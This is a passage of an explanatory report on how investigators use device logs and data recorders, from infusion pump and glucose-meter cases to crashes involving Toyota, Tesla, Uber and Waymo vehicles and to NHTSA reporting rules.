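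Ibey and colleagues concluded that the manufacturer had not designed the logs for investigations. They agreed with Bitan and Nunnally, who had earlier compared pump logs with aircraft "black boxes" and judged the logs poorly suited to investigating accidents. Ibey and colleagues recommended sending the whole event log to the server so that investigators would not have to track down the pumps. They also noted that others had proposed storing at least six months of data on the pumps.

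### The Edmonton overdose

A pump's log contributed more in another case because the error was simpler. On 31 July 2006 a 43-year-old woman with advanced throat cancer visited a clinic that Medical News Today identifies as the Cross Cancer Institute in Edmonton, Canada. She went home with a portable pump containing 5,250 mg of fluorouracil, a chemotherapy drug, which it was meant to deliver over four days. The pump delivered it in four hours, and she died on 22 August. The cancer authority brought in the Institute for Safe Medication Practices Canada (ISMP Canada), an independent non-profit organisation, which published the *Fluorouracil Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2007).

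The nurse who programmed the pump had to convert the total dose into millilitres an hour, and left out one step. The reported rates imply a concentration of about 45.6 mg per millilitre, which gives these two calculations:

- Correct: 5,250 mg ÷ 4 days ÷ 24 hours ÷ 45.6 mg/ml = 1.2 ml an hour
- As the nurse did it: 5,250 mg ÷ 4 days ÷ 45.6 mg/ml = 28.8 ml, which is the amount for a whole day

The nurse entered 28.8 as the hourly rate. The pharmacy's label seemed to confirm this because it showed the daily volume prominently and the hourly rate in brackets. A second nurse, who was on the way to another task and couldn't find a calculator, checked the calculation mentally and on paper and approved it.

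That evening the patient heard the pump beeping and found the bag empty. The next morning the unit manager and the nurse who had programmed the pump checked its data history and confirmed that the rate had been set wrong. The empty bag showed that the drug had gone in far too fast, but not whether the pump had been set wrong or had run faster than its setting. The history indicated a programming error, which brought the calculation, the label and the double check into question.

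In aviation, a person involved in the error would not have done this first reading. In Edmonton there is no sign that this distorted the result, since the history counted against the nurse.

The external team explained the mistake from other evidence. Three months after the overdose, it spent three days on site interviewing staff and watching them work, and a human factors engineer tested how easy the pump was to program. The analysis identified 16 causal factors. The pump had no dose limits to catch the error, and it did not display how long the infusion would last, which would have revealed that the treatment was set to run for four hours instead of the four days ordered. One menu option was labelled "mL" when it meant millilitres an hour.

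By then, the clinic had already changed its practice based on what the pump's history showed. It removed the daily volume from the label and made patients stay for an hour after an infusion began so that another nurse could check the settings. The external team also recommended redesigning portable pumps so that nobody could program an excessive rate. It found seven similar overdoses elsewhere, all fatal, but hospitals could find little or no information about them.

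### Missing readings in Bridgend

Unlike investigators in the hospital cases so far, police investigating the Princess of Wales Hospital in Bridgend, Wales, relied on entries that were missing from the log. Nurses there tested patients' blood sugar with handheld meters, wrote the results on paper charts and later placed the meters in a dock that uploaded the readings to a database. Police found that many of the written readings had no match in the database and concluded that nurses had made them up.

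Thimbleby (2018), in *Misunderstanding IT*, reports that the investigation covered about 70 nurses. Prosecutors charged several with wilful neglect. Three pleaded guilty, and two denied the charge and went to trial in Cardiff in 2015. Thimbleby, a computer scientist, gave expert evidence for the defence. The judge describes the data in the ruling, *R v Cahill; R v Pugh* (Crowther, 2017).

The prosecution's argument depended on every genuine reading reaching the database, but some readings could fail to get there. If a nurse scanned a staff badge instead of the patient's barcode, the meter still gave a correct reading, but the hospital's system filed it in a separate "reject" folder. Nurses had done this about 700 times. The system also rejected uploads when the hospital's network assigned a computer a new address. Thimbleby adds that each meter stored only about 2,000 readings, though some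 had performed nearly 5,000 tests. He also notes that police had not seized at least two meters that staff had docked on the ward.

The two expert witnesses, one of whom had supported the reliability of the meters and uploads, did not see the reject folder until the trial was under way. They spent two days analysing it together and found 18,546 rejected tests, none of which matched the missing readings. That alone would have helped the prosecution, but the experts agreed that the folder had lost a significant amount of data. The number of rejected tests should have risen and fallen roughly with the number of tests, yet there were long periods with no rejected tests and short bursts with almost twice as many rejected tests as accepted ones.

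A technician from Abbott, which made the meters and the database, then gave evidence. In 2013 the hospital had called the technician in because the system was running badly. The technician had moved rejected readings back into the main database and prepared the data that became the first electronic exhibit, without knowing about the investigation. The technician kept no notes and could not remember which staff numbers the hospital had asked about or whether any had matched.

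Thimbleby writes that the technician deleted data. The judge did not conclude this in the ruling, and the defence argued that nobody could tell whether missing files had been deleted or moved back into the main database. The judge compared the reject folder to an open pool that might be "susceptible to evaporation and seepage". A court could not tell whether a reading had never existed or had been rejected and lost without knowing everything that had been in both the folder and the database. The judge excluded the database evidence, and the prosecution dropped the case.

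The collapse of the case shows that a missing entry is evidence only if someone can demonstrate that the record is complete, as with Citigroup's missing alerts in 2021. It doesn't prove that the nurses took the readings. The judge noted that the hospital could have turned on a feature that tied every test to a patient's number, which would have made the results far easier to audit.

The weakness of the evidence came to light too late to help the three nurses who had pleaded guilty. Courts later sentenced them, some to prison. According to Thimbleby, the hospital also used the same database against a nurse in a disciplinary hearing after the trial.

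### Reading a log without its documentation

Bridgend also shows that investigators need to understand the system that produced a log. Neither expert knew what rules the software used to create the reject files, and the Abbott technician could not explain them. Martyn Thomas, a software engineer whom Morgan quotes, said that an investigator needs verified documentation of the system to know what each log entry reveals and how far to trust it. If a pump's log contains a dose rate, the investigator has to ask whether the user entered that value and whether the display showed them the same value to check.

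Suppose a nurse types 1.2, but a faulty key registers the 2 twice and the pump stores 1.22. The log might record the keys the software registered, the stored value, or the rate at which the motor ran. Any of these could be labeled "rate" in the log, and an investigator would need the design documents to tell which one it was. If the display rounded to one decimal place, the nurse would have seen 1.2 and had no reason to suspect an error.

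In Edmonton this uncertainty mattered little, because the figure in the pump's history also appeared in the nurse's calculation and on the pharmacy label. The dopamine investigators had no such check on what "communication error" meant. They relied on the manufacturer, which had an interest in the answer, to explain both the message and the coded entries. Its explanation shifted attention from the pump to cleaning and the nurse's response, although the investigators still criticised the display for giving no instructions.

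### Comparing pump logs with patient charts

Even a log that needs interpreting may be more accurate than the chart that staff fill in by hand. IVTEAM's *Monitoring infusion accuracy with IV pump event logs* reprints the abstract of a 2022 study by Tung, DeLaurentis and Yih, who linked pump logs with electronic patient records for 1,858 infusions of the antibiotic vancomycin at one American hospital. Doctors need to know when a vancomycin infusion ran to interpret the blood tests they use to adjust the dose.

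The start times in nurses' charts and pump logs differed by more than ten minutes in 19.1% of infusions. Finish times differed by that much in 24% of one-hour infusions and 32% of two-hour infusions. The researchers treated the pump's times as correct. That is reasonable because the pump logs its own starts and stops, but a wrong pump clock would produce the same discrepancy as late charting. The data came from six months in 2016, and the researchers called for similar studies at other hospitals.

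Charts can be wrong about doses as well as times. *Assessment of Electronic Clinical Monitoring Systems in the Pediatric Intensive Care Unit* compared the electronic record of 11 continuously infused drugs with recordings made at the bedside. For the average patient, only about 31% of the entries for drugs given matched the bedside recordings, and most of the errors were missing entries.

Hospitals could use pump data to find such errors before an accident. *Data Challenges With Real-Time Safety Event Detection And Clinical Decision Support* describes software that compares doctors' orders, the chart and the pump's data. If the chart shows the wrong rate but the pump ran at the right one, the patient received the correct treatment and only the chart needs fixing. If the pump also ran at the wrong rate, someone has to act immediately. To make these comparisons, the software puts all the records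 in time order, which the developers found harder than they expected.

### Who looks at the logs

The Health Services Safety Investigations Body found that English hospitals often did not inspect smart pump logs unless a patient had come to harm. It contrasted this with other safety-critical industries, where analysing such data is often compulsory. Manufacturers typically supply their own software for downloading logs, and it produces data in formats that are difficult to share. Many hospital groups own pumps from several manufacturers, so they can't reliably compare how well the dose limits work on different models. They also lack specialist staff to analyse the data.

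The logs of portable pumps are hard to check during treatment. Nurses can find past alarms only by going through particular menus, which is not part of the routine check, and engineers download the full log only when the pump is not in use. On the night Stephen's pump was blocked, the device next to him held evidence for more than six hours that he was getting no morphine. Some newer pumps send their alarms and data to staff remotely.

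The English investigators thought a law on sharing log data was not feasible in the short term. They recommended instead that NHS Supply Chain, which arranges purchasing for England's public hospitals, write an open format for event logs into its specification for infusion pumps. Hospitals may also buy pumps directly from the manufacturer, so the specification would not cover every pump.

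## Have vehicle recorders explained crashes involving automated control?

Vehicle recorders have mostly shown what drivers did with the pedals. That evidence undercut many complaints that Toyotas had accelerated by themselves, and it changed the first accounts of two Tesla crashes in Texas. The recorders have been much less useful for explaining what an automated system detected or why it acted. After fatal crashes in Williston, Tempe and Key Largo, that information came from logs that the developers kept for their own purposes. In the Key Largo case, the victims' lawyers needed more than five years and an outside expert to obtain it.

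### Two kinds of recorder

An event data recorder (EDR) is usually part of the computer that controls a car's airbags. It holds the last few seconds of data, constantly overwriting older data, and saves them only if the airbags fire or the car's speed changes abruptly. It was designed to explain crashes in which a human was driving.

A data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) records whether the human or the automated system was in control. Rules for these devices use an automation scale published by SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 2, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it constantly. At Level 3, the system drives in certain conditions and prompts the driver to take over when necessary. At Levels 4 and 5, no human needs to take over.

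| Rule | Vehicles covered | What the device must store |
|---|---|---|
| US Part 563 (EDR) | Cars and light trucks whose makers choose to fit a recorder | Speed, throttle or accelerator position, brake on or off, driver's seat belt, airbag timing, and the change in speed during the crash |
| EU General Safety Regulation (EDR) | All new cars and vans since July 2024, and new models of lorry and bus since January 2026 | Speed, braking, the vehicle's position and tilt, and the state of its safety systems |
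| German Road Traffic Act, section 63a | Vehicles with highly or fully automated functions | Time and satellite position when control changes hands, when the system asks the driver to take over, and when it has a fault |
| UN Regulation 157 (DSSAD) | Cars with a Level 3 system that keeps them in lane on motorways | A time-stamped entry for each activation, switch-off, takeover request, emergency manoeuvre, detected collision and serious failure |
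| China's GB 44497-2024 (DSSAD) | New models with automated driving at Level 3 or above, since January 2026 | Similar entries, plus a stretch of data around a crash that covers the car's motion and surroundings |

The rules also differ on storage and access. A DSSAD under Regulation 157 must hold at least 2,500 entries, about six months of use, and its clock need only be accurate to within a second. German law requires the data to be deleted after six months, or after three years if the vehicle has been in an accident. EU law bars an EDR from storing anything that identifies the individual vehicle or its owner. In the United States, the Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes EDR data the vehicle owner's property, so others can read it only with consent or under one of several legal exceptions.

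Suppose a Level 3 car issues a takeover request at 10:15:02, the driver takes control at 10:15:09, and the car hits a barrier at 10:15:12. The DSSAD would show that the driver had been in control for about three seconds. Under Regulation 157, it would not show when the sensors first detected the barrier, so nobody could tell from it whether the request should have come sooner. The Chinese standard comes closest to requiring that information.

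Few cars have carried a DSSAD for long. Honda leased about 100 Level 3 cars in Japan in 2021, and Mercedes-Benz began selling a Level 3 system in Germany in 2022. The United States has no DSSAD rule. In May 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the vehicle safety regulator, declined a request from engineers at the IEEE, a professional body, to adopt their DSSAD standard. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) explains that the request went beyond the rule under discussion. The agency is helping to draft global rules for automated driving, which may include a DSSAD.

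### Five seconds or twenty

When NHTSA issued Part 563 in 2006, it required recorders to save five seconds of data before a crash, with two readings a second. At 60 miles an hour a car travels 44 feet between readings, so the recorder can miss a brief press of the brake. In 2015 Congress told NHTSA to work out how long a recording investigators need. The agency's study found that five seconds covered less than 1% of the total time in intersection events, while 20 seconds would cover up to 95% of the stages of crossing an intersection. Comparing the two figures exaggerates the improvement, because one is a share of time and the other a share of stages. But a driver could plausibly take more than five seconds to run a red light, swerve and hit another car.

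In December 2024, NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) raised the requirement for pre-crash data to 20 seconds at ten readings a second. A recorder that had saved about ten readings of the car's speed would now save about 200. The UN rules on these recorders, which Europe applies, still require five seconds.

The new requirement has not taken effect. The carmakers' alliance, SAE's EDR committee and Fiat Chrysler's American company all asked NHTSA to reconsider it, arguing that a crash can cut the car's power, so the recorder needs a larger reserve to finish writing a longer file (NHTSA, 2025). In May 2026 NHTSA kept the 20-second requirement but delayed it. A quarter of each large manufacturer's EDR-equipped vehicles must comply from September 2028, and all of them from September 2031. Low-volume manufacturers have until 2032.

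NHTSA had estimated that the upgrade would cost between $0.87 and $2.20 per vehicle. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, opposed the delay, arguing that the change needed little more than software and some memory. Part 563 applies only to cars that have a recorder, which gave carmakers a strong bargaining position. Their alliance warned that they could switch the recorders off where a redesign was not feasible by the deadline, and NHTSA cited that risk when it gave carmakers more time.

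NHTSA couldn't estimate how many lives the longer recording would save because, even if the data contributed to a better safety standard, the agency had no way to determine how much of the benefit came from the data. It had the same difficulty in 2006.

### Toyota's unintended acceleration

In 2009 and 2010 many Toyota owners complained that their cars had sped up on their own. Some suspected the electronic throttle, in which software controls engine power using signals from the accelerator pedal. NHTSA asked NASA to examine the throttle, and NHTSA itself inspected cars from reported incidents.

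The recorders supplied some of the strongest evidence against an electronic cause. According to NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011), they indicated that, except in one case where the pedal was trapped, drivers had pressed the accelerator and either had not braked or had braked only in the last second or so. This pattern fits drivers pressing the wrong pedal, as do the many complaints that the brakes had seemed not to work.

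These were voluntary records. Part 563 applied only to vehicles built from September 2012, so no American rule had set the format or required Toyota to let others read the files. NHTSA had to obtain ten of Toyota's own readers, and its *Toyota EDR Software Versions* describes how the agency checked whether their results were consistent. In *Eves EDR Data Findings* (2010), a consultant for the owner of a 2007 Toyota Tundra reports watching a Toyota engineer download data from the truck's recorder and get only part of the file, with implausible values. The consultant was working for one side, but a standard format and an independent reader would have made such disputes easier to settle.

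The sample was also limited because recorders save data only after an impact, so it left out cars that surged and stopped safely. Most complaints involved cars that were stationary or moving very slowly when the acceleration began. NHTSA attributed the few long, high-speed incidents, which it considered the most dangerous, to floor mats that held the accelerator down rather than to drivers pressing the wrong pedal.

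NASA found no electronic cause of large throttle openings. It identified a theoretical way two faults could combine to accelerate the car, but found no evidence that this had happened on the road.

The recorder data did not lead to the main repairs, because Toyota had already recalled more than seven million vehicles to fix pedals that stuck or that floor mats could trap. The data helped rule out further electronic defects and gave NHTSA a reason to study how pedal placement affects driver mistakes. The U.S. Department of Transportation also said it would propose, by the end of 2011, requiring recorders in all passenger vehicles. NHTSA made the proposal a year late and withdrew it in 2019, because manufacturers were already fitting recorders to nearly every new car.

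### The Bookout trial

In 2007 Jean Bookout's 2005 Toyota Camry sped down an exit ramp in Oklahoma and crashed, injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Toyota argued that Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal. The Camry had no recorder to confirm or refute this, according to Middleboro Review's *Embedded Expert* (2013).

The plaintiffs therefore built their case on the software. Their expert, Michael Barr, and his team spent about 18 months studying Toyota's code in a secure room. His trial slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, argue that NASA had been working with incorrect information on several points:

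- NASA believed that the main processor's memory could detect and correct errors, but in this model it could not.
- Toyota told NASA that the program used 41% of a particular area of memory. Barr calculated 94%, which made it much more likely that data would overflow and corrupt other values.
- NASA did not receive the code for a second chip that was supposed to catch faults in the first.

The engine software ran 24 programs, called tasks, at once. Barr argued that one corrupted bit could stop a task he called Task X, which read the accelerator pedal and also ran most of the safety checks. If it stopped, the throttle could stay open and the checks that should have closed it would not run. In tests on Camrys, engineers deliberately stopped the task, and one car accelerated from 68 to over 90 miles an hour. If the driver was already touching the brake when the task stopped, the engine kept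 powering the car until the driver took their foot completely off the brake.

These tests showed that the failure was possible, but not that it had happened to Bookout. Each of the 24 tasks could be running or stopped, giving more than 16 million combinations, and Barr's team could test only a few. The Camry's software kept no log of such errors, and restarting the engine cleared them. Barr conceded that he could not identify the specific defect with certainty. He considered a software fault more likely than the alternatives because the car had taken too long to stop, a witness described Bookout braking, and inspections found no mechanical fault or trapped pedal.

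In October 2013 the jury ordered Toyota to pay $3 million, and the company settled before it could consider punitive damages. In comments reproduced in the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), Barr said his team had found the malfunction that NASA had looked for.

That conclusion conflicts with the recorder evidence less than it might seem to. In the scenario Barr considered most dangerous, the driver's foot is on the brake. In nearly all the recorder-equipped cars that NHTSA inspected, the driver did not brake until the very end. The recordings are therefore good evidence that Barr's scenario did not cause most of those crashes, but they cannot rule it out in a car without a recorder.

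An EDR in Bookout's car would probably have settled the main factual dispute. Data showing the brake on, the accelerator pedal released and the throttle open would have strongly supported her account. But Part 563 lets manufacturers record either the accelerator pedal or the throttle. If the recorder had stored the throttle but not the pedal, investigators could not have determined whether her foot or corrupted software had opened it. Identifying the software fault would also have required a log of the program's own errors, which neither Part 563 nor the EU rules clearly require.

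### Two Teslas in Texas

EDR data can also correct false reports about automation. On 17 April 2021 a Tesla Model S crashed near Spring, Texas, killing two men, and early reports said that nobody had been in the driver's seat. The fire damaged the recorder, but the NTSB, the US transport safety board, repaired it with help from the module's manufacturer. According to The Verge Today (2021), the data indicated that both front seats were occupied and that the driver had pressed the accelerator as far as 98.8%.

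The EDR did not show whether Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, had been steering. Investigators tested a similar car at the crash site and could turn on its adaptive cruise control but not its automatic steering. Autopilot requires both (NTSB, 2021). In its final report, the Board attributed the crash to speed and the driver's impairment by alcohol and sedating antihistamines. The evidence of impairment came from toxicology tests.

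The second crash happened in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026. A Tesla Model 3 failed to turn at the end of a residential street and hit a house at more than 70 miles an hour, killing a woman inside. The driver told police that the car's Full Self-Driving software was on, according to Fortune (2026). Within four weeks, NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) reported that the driver had engaged the software but had then overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

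The preliminary report doesn't identify which of the car's records supplied this information. A basic EDR would have shown the accelerator at 100% without indicating that the software was on. A DSSAD would have shown who was in control, but no DSSAD rule covers Level 2 systems such as Full Self-Driving. The data also doesn't show why the driver pressed the pedal. He might have mistaken it for the brake or been reacting to something the car did. The NTSB is still investigating, and Tesla is a party to the inquiry.

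### Williston

The NTSB first ran into these limits when it investigated a May 2016 crash near Williston, Florida. A Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove under the side of a lorry crossing the highway, killing the Tesla's driver, Joshua Brown. The car had no EDR of the kind Part 563 describes, and no rule required one. It stored a large amount of data for Tesla's own use, but investigators needed the company's help to interpret it.

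With that help, the NTSB established that Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and that the system had detected Brown's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds in total. Neither Autopilot nor Brown braked for the lorry. The NTSB concluded that Tesla's design let drivers rely on the system for too long, and on roads it was not built for. A standard EDR would have recorded the speed and the lack of braking, but the finding about Brown's hands, which was much of the evidence against the design, required Tesla's data.

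In September 2017 the NTSB recommended a standard set of data for vehicles with automated control, which investigators could read without depending on the manufacturer. Fortune (2018) reports that NHTSA replied the following February that it was working with industry groups on a standard and would rely on voluntary guidance in the meantime. The next month, the driver of a Tesla Model X on Autopilot died in a crash in Mountain View, California. While the NTSB was still investigating, Tesla announced on its website that the driver's hands had not been on the wheel, and the NTSB soon removed the company from the inquiry for releasing information early. In an air crash investigation, the country in charge would have held the recorder, so the manufacturer could not have chosen which findings to publish first.

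After the Williston crash, Tesla made Autopilot safer with a September 2016 software update that relied more on radar and locked out drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings. The update came a year before the NTSB finished its report, so Tesla had evidently acted on its own data. Tesla did not adopt the NTSB's recommendation to limit Autopilot to the kinds of road it was designed for.

### Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The vehicle was a Volvo with Uber's own driving system and a safety operator at the wheel. The NTSB relied on Uber for data from the system, and its final report is one of the most detailed public accounts of an automated vehicle's failure.

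| Seconds before impact | What Uber's data showed |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification changes several times between "vehicle" and "other". |
| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle. |
| 1.5 | It changes the classification to "other" again, and she is now partly in the car's path. |
| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle and recognises the danger, but a built-in delay stops it from braking hard. |
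| 0.2 | The delay ends, an alarm sounds and the car begins to slow. |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel. |

Investigators needed Uber's account of the design, as well as the table, to explain why the car failed to stop. Each time the system changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was moving steadily across the road. It also could not classify someone as a pedestrian unless that person was near a crosswalk. Uber had deliberately added a one-second pause before emergency braking to prevent unnecessary stops, and left it to the operator to intervene. A camera inside the car showed that the operator was looking down at the time.

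Uber also ran something close to the test that Mahale proposes for explaining an automated decision. It put the sensor data from the crash through a newer version of its software, which identified Herzberg as a pedestrian about four and a half seconds before the impact and would have started braking more than four seconds before it. Uber could change the software while keeping the recorded scene the same because it had stored the raw sensor data. However, the newer version included several changes, so the test could not show how much each one mattered, and Uber carried out the test itself.

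Uber removed the delay, stopped discarding the tracking history and left the Volvo's own emergency braking on during tests. Tempe is therefore the clearest case in which a vehicle's record was used at all three levels: reconstruction, causal explanation and safety action. No law had required the record. An EDR would have shown that the car barely slowed, and a DSSAD under Regulation 157 would have added that the automated system was driving. Neither would have shown the changing classifications, which Uber had kept because its engineers needed the data to develop the system. Uber chose to share them with the NTSB.

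### Benavides v. Tesla

A firm may be less forthcoming when it faces a lawsuit. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the parked vehicle, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

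Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the car immediately uploaded a "collision snapshot", including what its cameras had detected, to Tesla's servers. Once Tesla's system confirmed receipt, the car marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas routinely did.

About two months later, a police investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied some data to a thumb drive and said the data was corrupted. The snapshot was on the other computer, the Autopilot unit. The technician testified he had never switched that unit on, but Tesla later withdrew his account because other evidence contradicted it.

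For years Tesla told the plaintiffs that it could not find the snapshot. In 2024 the plaintiffs' lawyers retrieved the computers from the police and hired an anonymous hacker known for recovering data from damaged Teslas. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot unit, but the hacker objected that it might update itself and overwrite the evidence. He worked from a copy of its memory instead, and within minutes he found the data marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received it.

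A member of Tesla's Autopilot team testified that someone at the company had probably deleted the server copy, but Tesla later said in court that it had held the data all along. Its lawyer called its handling of the data "clumsy" but denied any impropriety. Judge Beth Bloom found insufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data intentionally, but ordered the company to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering it.

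The snapshot showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, but was planning a path straight through them. At 62 miles an hour, the car would have covered those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. Tesla argued that the images proved an attentive driver could have stopped. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. Even an alarm at the moment of detection would have left him less than two seconds, so the timing matters less than why the system was available on that road and whether it checked that he was watching.

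Other records helped Tesla. According to its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025), the car gave McGee one audible and four visual warnings in the last 75 seconds, including one that the cruise control would not brake because his foot was on the accelerator.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Tesla was ordered to pay $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the 11th Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby that filed a brief for Tesla in July, lists the appeal as pending. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida's attorney general has asked the court to throw out the verdict or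 limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, about $128 million.

The verdict is weak evidence of what the snapshot proved about Autopilot, because it is hard to know how much the missing data influenced the jury. Bloom had ruled that Tesla's handling of the data after the crash could not justify punitive damages, but she let the plaintiffs argue that it showed the company knew its system was defective. Tesla says the dispute over the data was irrelevant and prejudicial, and wants a new trial partly on those grounds.

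A mandated EDR would have recorded McGee's speed and his foot on the accelerator, which helped Tesla, but not the camera data that the plaintiffs needed. A DSSAD would have added little, because nobody disputed that Autopilot was on. The snapshot also shows that requiring a company to create a file is not enough. The police had the Autopilot unit for five years without being able to read it, and the person who did read it says Tesla has since tightened its controls so much that he could not repeat the work.

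### What investigators need

In *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, a study for the UK government, Arnold and Perren (2022) concluded that an inquiry's success would depend on whether investigators could obtain the vehicle's data and interpret it. They expected manufacturers' wish to protect commercial secrets to make this harder. They also pointed out that a software update can change how a vehicle behaves after regulators have approved it, so investigators need to know more than how the model behaved when it went on sale.

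One proposal would divide the work of investigating collisions among three bodies. The police would look for crimes by human drivers, a regulator would check whether the vehicle met its safety requirements, and an independent authority would look for lessons without assigning blame. The independent authority would have its own powers to collect evidence and, at least at first, would investigate every collision involving a vehicle at Level 3 or above. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 has since provided for inspectors of this kind in Great Britain, modelled on those who investigate air accidents.

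Arnold and Perren also wanted investigators to learn from near misses, which today's recorders capture poorly. If Uber's system had lost track of a pedestrian in the same way but she had stepped back before being hit, an EDR would have overwritten the data within seconds.

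## Do mandatory incident reports show how safe a system is?

Even a full explanation of the Tempe crash can't show how often Uber's test cars crashed, or whether human drivers would have done better. That takes statistics, which could come from the reports some regulators now require. The most useful are those required by a 2021 NHTSA order, which makes companies report crashes involving automated driving. Researchers have used these reports to show that Waymo's robotaxis have far fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, but they also needed mileage figures that no federal rule requires Waymo to publish. California's reports on interrupted test drives and the FDA's reports on faulty medical devices have revealed much less.

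### Why a count of crashes is not enough

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by exposure, which is how much opportunity the cars had to crash. Exposure is usually measured in miles driven. Suppose a robotaxi company reports 40 crashes in a year in a city where human drivers have four crashes per million miles.

- If its cars drove 20 million miles, the rate is 40 ÷ 20 = 2 crashes per million miles, half the human rate.
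- If they drove 5 million miles, the rate is 40 ÷ 5 = 8 crashes per million miles, twice the human rate.

A company that drives more will usually report more crashes. *Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2016 study of early tests in California, found a strong correlation (0.73) between each company's monthly accidents and its monthly automated miles.

The number of crashes can therefore rise while the cars become safer. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that automated vehicles in the United States had 9.4 incidents per million miles in 2024 and 5.4 in 2025, while their mileage grew about 3.3 times. Those figures imply that the number of incidents nearly doubled, from roughly 530 to 1,010.

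The mileage is uncertain because few companies publish theirs. The paper estimated the total from Waymo's mileage by assuming that Waymo had driven about 58% of all automated miles, the average of two estimates, 49% and 68%. Using either estimate alone would put the 2025 rate between about 4.3 and 7.4, still below the 2024 rate. However, NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many minor crashes in June 2025, which may have lowered the rate without making any car safer.

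### What the federal order requires

The current version of NHTSA's order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), applies to about 100 named manufacturers and operators. It covers crashes on public roads in which the automated system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash.

| Automation | Crashes that the company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2, where the driver must supervise | Someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Five days after the company learns of the crash |
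| Level 3 and above | Any of the above, or a tow truck removed a vehicle | Five days after the company learns of the crash |
| Level 3 and above | Other crashes that probably caused over $1,000 of damage, or less if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | The 15th of the following month |

A company that fails to report on time, fully and truthfully risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day. NHTSA publishes the reports, but companies can ask it to withhold the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. The reporting order runs until April 2028. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements* reports that the agency planned to replace it with a permanent rule.

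Earlier versions of the order gave companies one day to report the worst crashes. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), which the agency had to file to keep collecting the reports, explains why it relaxed the deadline. Agency staff often did not follow up for several days, and most companies contacted NHTSA directly as soon as they learned of a particularly noteworthy crash. The order therefore did little to speed up reports of those crashes. It probably matters more for ordinary crashes, which companies had less reason to report voluntarily.

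The order will cost about $3.1 million a year, about 2% of the Consolidated Audit Trail's budget for 2026. Companies will spend about $2.4 million of that writing the reports, and NHTSA's staff time will account for the other $0.7 million. NHTSA expects about 9,574 reports a year and estimates that its staff will spend 15 minutes each on three-quarters of them and two hours each on the rest.

### From reports to defect investigations

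NHTSA wrote the order to find defects, not to measure crash rates. Where a government form requires it to state how it has actually used the information, NHTSA calls the reports a primary source of information on possible defects, but it doesn't name any investigation or recall that began with one.

A defect investigation also showed that manufacturers can lack data on many crashes. When NHTSA closed its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024, it said that Tesla mainly received data on crashes that had set off an airbag or a similar device. Airbags deploy in only about 18% of the crashes that police record.

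NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that many Level 2 cars can't send crash data to the manufacturer, which may never hear of a crash unless the owner gets in touch. A company whose cars send detailed data may therefore report more crashes than one whose cars send none, even if the first company's cars are safer.

The reports also depend on how candid the company is. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi struck her and dragged her as it pulled over. Cruise's first reports under the order left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for this. With a flight recorder or a car's event data recorder, the company would not have chosen what to record.

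Some dangerous behaviour never causes a crash, so nobody has to report it. In late 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past school buses that had stopped for children. Cameras on buses in Austin, Texas, had recorded a series of these violations, but the order did not apply to them because the cars had hit nobody.

### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

Waymo's own researchers produced the first large comparisons. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study, covered 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody at the wheel. The researchers sorted the crashes into 11 types and compared the rate for each with a human rate calculated from police crash reports and state mileage data. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

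Waymo's published figures cover about 271 million miles through June 2026. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 55 crashes. That implies about 3 crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers. Three is a small number, but six would still have been about 90% below the human figure.

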